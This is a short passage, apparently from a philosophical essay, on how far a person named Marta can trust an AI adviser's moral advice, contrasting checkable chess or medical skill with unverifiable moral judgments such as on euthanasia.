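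If Marta does ask, and is willing to change her mind, she still has to decide how far to trust the answer. A weak chess player can tell that a program plays better than he does because it beats him. Marta can't check in the same way whether moral advice turned out well, because she would have to judge the result by the values in question. She can check whether the adviser is right about medicine, whether its predictions come true, and whether it finds real mistakes in her reasoning. If it passed all these tests for years, she would have some reason to listen when it told her that her view of euthanasia was wrong. But Owen's adviser might have an equally good record and be telling him that Marta's view was right.
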